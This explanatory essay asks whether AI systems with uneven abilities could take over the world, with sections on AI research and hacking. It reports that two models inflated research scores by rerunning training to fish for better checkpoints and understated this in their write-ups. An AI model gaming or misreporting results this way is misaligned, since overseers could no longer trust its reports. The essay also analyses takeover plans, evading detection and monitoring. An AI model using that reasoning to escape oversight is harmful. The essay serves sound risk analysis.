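A system can beat people at a task without being better at every part of it. An AI might understand people no better than a good salesperson does, yet be more persuasive because it knows much more about each listener and chooses its words more carefully. Similarly, a model with mediocre judgment about software design could outperform programmers because it works faster, costs less and keeps track of more information at once.

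Small advantages can also multiply. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, describes a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each step, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have more layers of planning, and a factor of two at each of five layers would multiply to a factor of 32. The essay adds that a team of AIs never has to wait for its one expert, because it can copy the expert.

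An uneven system can have others do the steps it can't. Human rulers relied on soldiers, engineers and clerks to conquer countries, so it would be strange to require an AI to do everything by itself. It could pay people who didn't know what they were contributing to, or use other AI systems, much as workarounds already help models finish ordinary jobs.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who devised the ten-ability AGI score, also define several kinds of AI that would be dangerous without being AGI. One kind could create new pathogens and cause a pandemic. Others could run complex cyber campaigns against infrastructure, sustain themselves indefinitely, or do all AI research without people. None of these definitions requires matching a well-educated adult in all ten abilities, so such systems could arrive before AGI. The list better supports the claim that an uneven AI could be catastrophic than the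 claim that it could dominate the world, because an AI could start a pandemic and gain nothing from it.

### Long plans, early mistakes and rivals

To take over the world, an AI would have to gather resources, avoid being shut down, defeat or win over its opponents, and then keep what it had gained. These steps require different skills, and errors compound over a long sequence. An AI is most likely to make errors in work it has never practiced, and it could not practice world takeover on a large set of examples.

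More thinking can't replace all of the missing practice. Some problems are too complex to calculate exactly, and others depend on facts the AI doesn't have. A new weapon, for example, would probably need physical experiments, which take time and which others might notice.

Early mistakes would also make people more cautious. If a hostile AI tried something and failed, developers could shut it down, monitor its successors more closely and change how they train them, which would make the next attempt harder. As long as defenses improved faster than the systems did, a series of failed attempts would leave people safer than before.

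Opponents would look for whatever the AI did worst, as the researchers who beat KataGo did. The AI's developers would have a large advantage in this search because they could test copies of it as often as they liked.

Finally, the opponents would have AI too. A general system might be worse at defending a network than a program built only for that, just as chatbots are worse at chess than chess engines. Even if the AI were far ahead of unaided people, it would need a lead over all its rivals combined. No developer seems to have such a lead now. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

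People who worry that a few great strengths could be enough can answer some of these objections. Developers may never train a system to take over the world, but they want it to plan, persuade, protect networks and run large organizations. The skills needed to run a multinational company overlap heavily with those needed to overpower one. General-purpose models also tend to improve at many tasks together, whereas a person who spends a year on chemistry learns little law. If teams of specialized programs are stronger than one general system, the attacker could be such a team.

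The sceptics can reply that getting outside help risks exposure. If an AI hired 50 people and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be only a 36% chance that nobody did.

### The price of a failed attempt

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure exposes the plan with probability *d*. If the AI can keep trying until somebody notices, its chance of success is

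*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

A system that is bad at the step and succeeds only one time in ten would have these chances:

| Chance that a failure exposes the plan | Success at one step | Success at five such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 65% |
| 10% | 53% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.001% |

A weakness that causes failures does no harm if nobody sees them, but it leaves a long plan little chance of success if people usually notice. Success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to success in a conflict. A model can produce a thousand wrong proofs in private, but it can't make a thousand failed attempts to bribe officials without being noticed.

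The formula assumes that repeated attempts are independent, which can overstate the AI's chances, since a system that lacks an ability altogether gains nothing by trying again. It can also understate them by treating discovery as the end of the plan, because people might ignore the warning, disagree about what it meant or be unable to stop a system that many companies depended on.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

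Morris and colleagues argue that unevenness affects which kind of risk is greatest. They describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow domain but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, which makes accidents more likely. It could also be very useful to someone with bad intentions.

A specialist system may be unable to carry out a complex plan across several domains without people to fill the gaps. Morris and colleagues therefore hypothesize that it arguably poses a lower risk of escaping human control than a system with even abilities, but researchers still have to test this.

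The argument works best when the people filling the gaps can see the whole plan. An engineer who corrects an AI's decisions every day has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong, while a contractor who does one small step is much less likely to notice. Human involvement doesn't protect anybody if the person filling the gaps wants the damage done.

Morris and colleagues recommend watching a system's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so if a model's weakest abilities improve, that might be a warning that it can soon carry out complex plans. They think a model probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to affect the world much, however good it is at mathematics. But someone who watched only the weakest abilities could miss a sudden advance in a strong one. Their example is an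 AI that becomes much better at finding software flaws and puts power grids or banks at risk before defenders are ready.

### The route through AI research

Intelligence amplification could give an AI all the other superpowers, so its skill at AI research is especially important. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's skills. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. Epoch compared their techniques with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

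Neither model came close to the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. Comparing results after similar training times and counting only legitimate improvements reduced the figure to 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying methods already available to Sol. According to the full report (Owen, 2026), Fable achieved 2%, which amounts to no real improvement.

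Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If luck typically moves a score by one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Fable wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

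An AI that did this while improving itself would build each generation on gains that didn't exist. But the cause may not be a lack of ability, since the transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. A model that can tell luck from progress might be more careful if its goal were real progress. Owen and Bye can't tell how much the behavior reflects cheating, confusion or incoherence.

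Having the right idea wasn't enough either. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the paper, but neither matched its result. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly reproducing the human method. Fable 5.1 also tried to reproduce it, but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

In Epoch's test, the models couldn't match one good piece of published research. That is a higher standard than matching a typical researcher, because Epoch chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Most researchers with the same computing budget wouldn't invent anything as good.

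Evidence from inside the laboratories is more impressive, especially METR's estimate that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

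The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Sol also post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague instruction. So Sol could carry out post-training with existing techniques, even though it failed to invent a good new one.

These findings are compatible because the models in Epoch's test worked alone and had to come up with their own idea, while in the laboratories people can choose the direction and catch mistakes as the models do the engineering. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering has been a serious bottleneck in AI research, so a model that is good at it can speed up the work even if its ideas are poor. People may also be directing less of the work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic estimates people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction, though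 these could include the most important ones.

A faster pace doesn't automatically produce a decisive lead. If one laboratory kept up each of METR's possible rates for a year while a rival continued at the old pace, it would gain this much:

| Pace relative to rival | Lead after one year, in months of the rival's progress |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 2.9 | 23 |

A year's lead would be very large in this industry. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and rivals are also using AI to speed up, so the real lead should be smaller. Second Thoughts adds that researchers still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. Its author couldn't say whether superintelligent researchers would make progress three or a thousand times as fast. A rival might keep up with a threefold speedup by buying more hardware, but it would have no chance against a thousandfold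 one.

Research therefore looks like a possible route to a decisive advantage for a laboratory with capable staff, but a much less likely one for current models acting alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

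An AI might not need to improve itself in secret, since its developers are already trying to remove its weaknesses. This is the best argument against relying on those weaknesses for safety. For a hostile AI, though, the drawback is that the improved successor might not share its goals.

### The route through hacking

The strongest evidence that an AI already has something like one of Bostrom's superpowers comes from hacking. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), reported that two models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no weakness that its builders had planted on purpose. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest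 cyber test in five hours*, who gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate on this network, under the same conditions, is above 78%. The conditions favored the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

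The lack of a security team matters most for a takeover. It sets *d*, the chance that a failure exposes the plan, to zero in the formula above, so the models could fail any number of times without anyone locking them out.

Another evaluation suggests that staying hidden is where GPT-6 Astra is weakest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports its average success on three kinds of short exercise, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's:

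| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Abilities within hacking are therefore uneven too. The new model had perfect scores on two skills and almost no improvement on the third. If a campaign had to evade detection at five separate targets, with a 52% chance at each, it would succeed at all five only about 4% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because an exercise score doesn't measure the chance of escaping notice in a real company. An attacker who wanted to do damage quickly might not care about being noticed.

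Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's results, which support rating both Astra models "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI uses this rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but it was a simulation with nobody defending it, and the best-protected real systems are likely to be harder to attack.

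A model that could break into almost any company would still have to turn that access into lasting power. At $168 each, a thousand break-ins would cost $168,000, so money would hardly limit an attacker. But a thousand break-ins would also alert the world. Companies could disconnect their systems, restore backups and use similar models to find the flaws first. To dominate them, the attacker would have to overcome these defenses, and Zero Energy didn't test whether a model could.

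The same result is more worrying as a sign of future misuse. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, people with bad intentions could have models as capable as these by about mid-2027, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. Most would have no chance of ruling the world, but they could do great harm. This fits Morris and colleagues' view that a specialist is especially dangerous in the wrong hands.

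### Weaknesses that would block each route

A weakness may be serious on one route and almost irrelevant on the other:

| Weakness | AI research | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of research ideas | Blocks a system working alone, but good researchers can make up for it | Matters little if known approaches are enough |
| Presenting luck as progress | Blocks a system working alone if it can't do better | Matters little, since access is easy to check |
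| Poor evasion | Matters only if the AI hides its work from its developers | Could block a long campaign, but not a quick attack |
| Poor planning over months | Slows the work, but staff can help | Could keep break-ins from leading to lasting power |
| No taste in websites | Matters little | Matters little |

The routes can also support each other. An AI that was good at hacking might steal the computing power it needed for research, then use the research to become better at evasion, so blocking each route separately might not be enough. But this combined plan requires the AI to stay hidden for months while it uses a lot of stolen hardware, which makes poor evasion more of a handicap. It also requires the AI to do good research without its developers' help, which the models couldn't do in Epoch's test.

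The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't show that any current model could gain a decisive advantage by itself, though it shows that the obstacles are fairly specific. A model that could judge research ideas well and avoid detection would overcome two of the most important ones, even if it remained worse than people at dozens of other tasks.

### The view from an average score

A forecaster who followed only an average would have had little warning of the Zero Energy result. The average of Irregular's three scores rose only seven points, from 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 84% for GPT-6 Astra, while results on the institute's hardest network went from no successes to 11 out of 11. The average also does not show the most reassuring part of the profile, which is that evasion hardly improved.

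Broader averages have the same problem. Hong and colleagues point out that many of the tests behind them measure progress against earlier AI rather than people. A forecaster who saw that Fable and Astra models had similar scores on Epoch's index could not infer that they were equally good at hacking. The AI Security Institute has not yet reported Zero Energy results for any other company's models.

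Tracking one ability separately works better, but it doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat the new projection too. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said in December that his team had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer.

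A forecaster with the separate scores would at least have known that attack skills were improving rapidly while evasion was not. The next step in judging how close such a system is to a decisive advantage would be to repeat the test with a security team on duty and see whether the models could still get in and how long they could stay.
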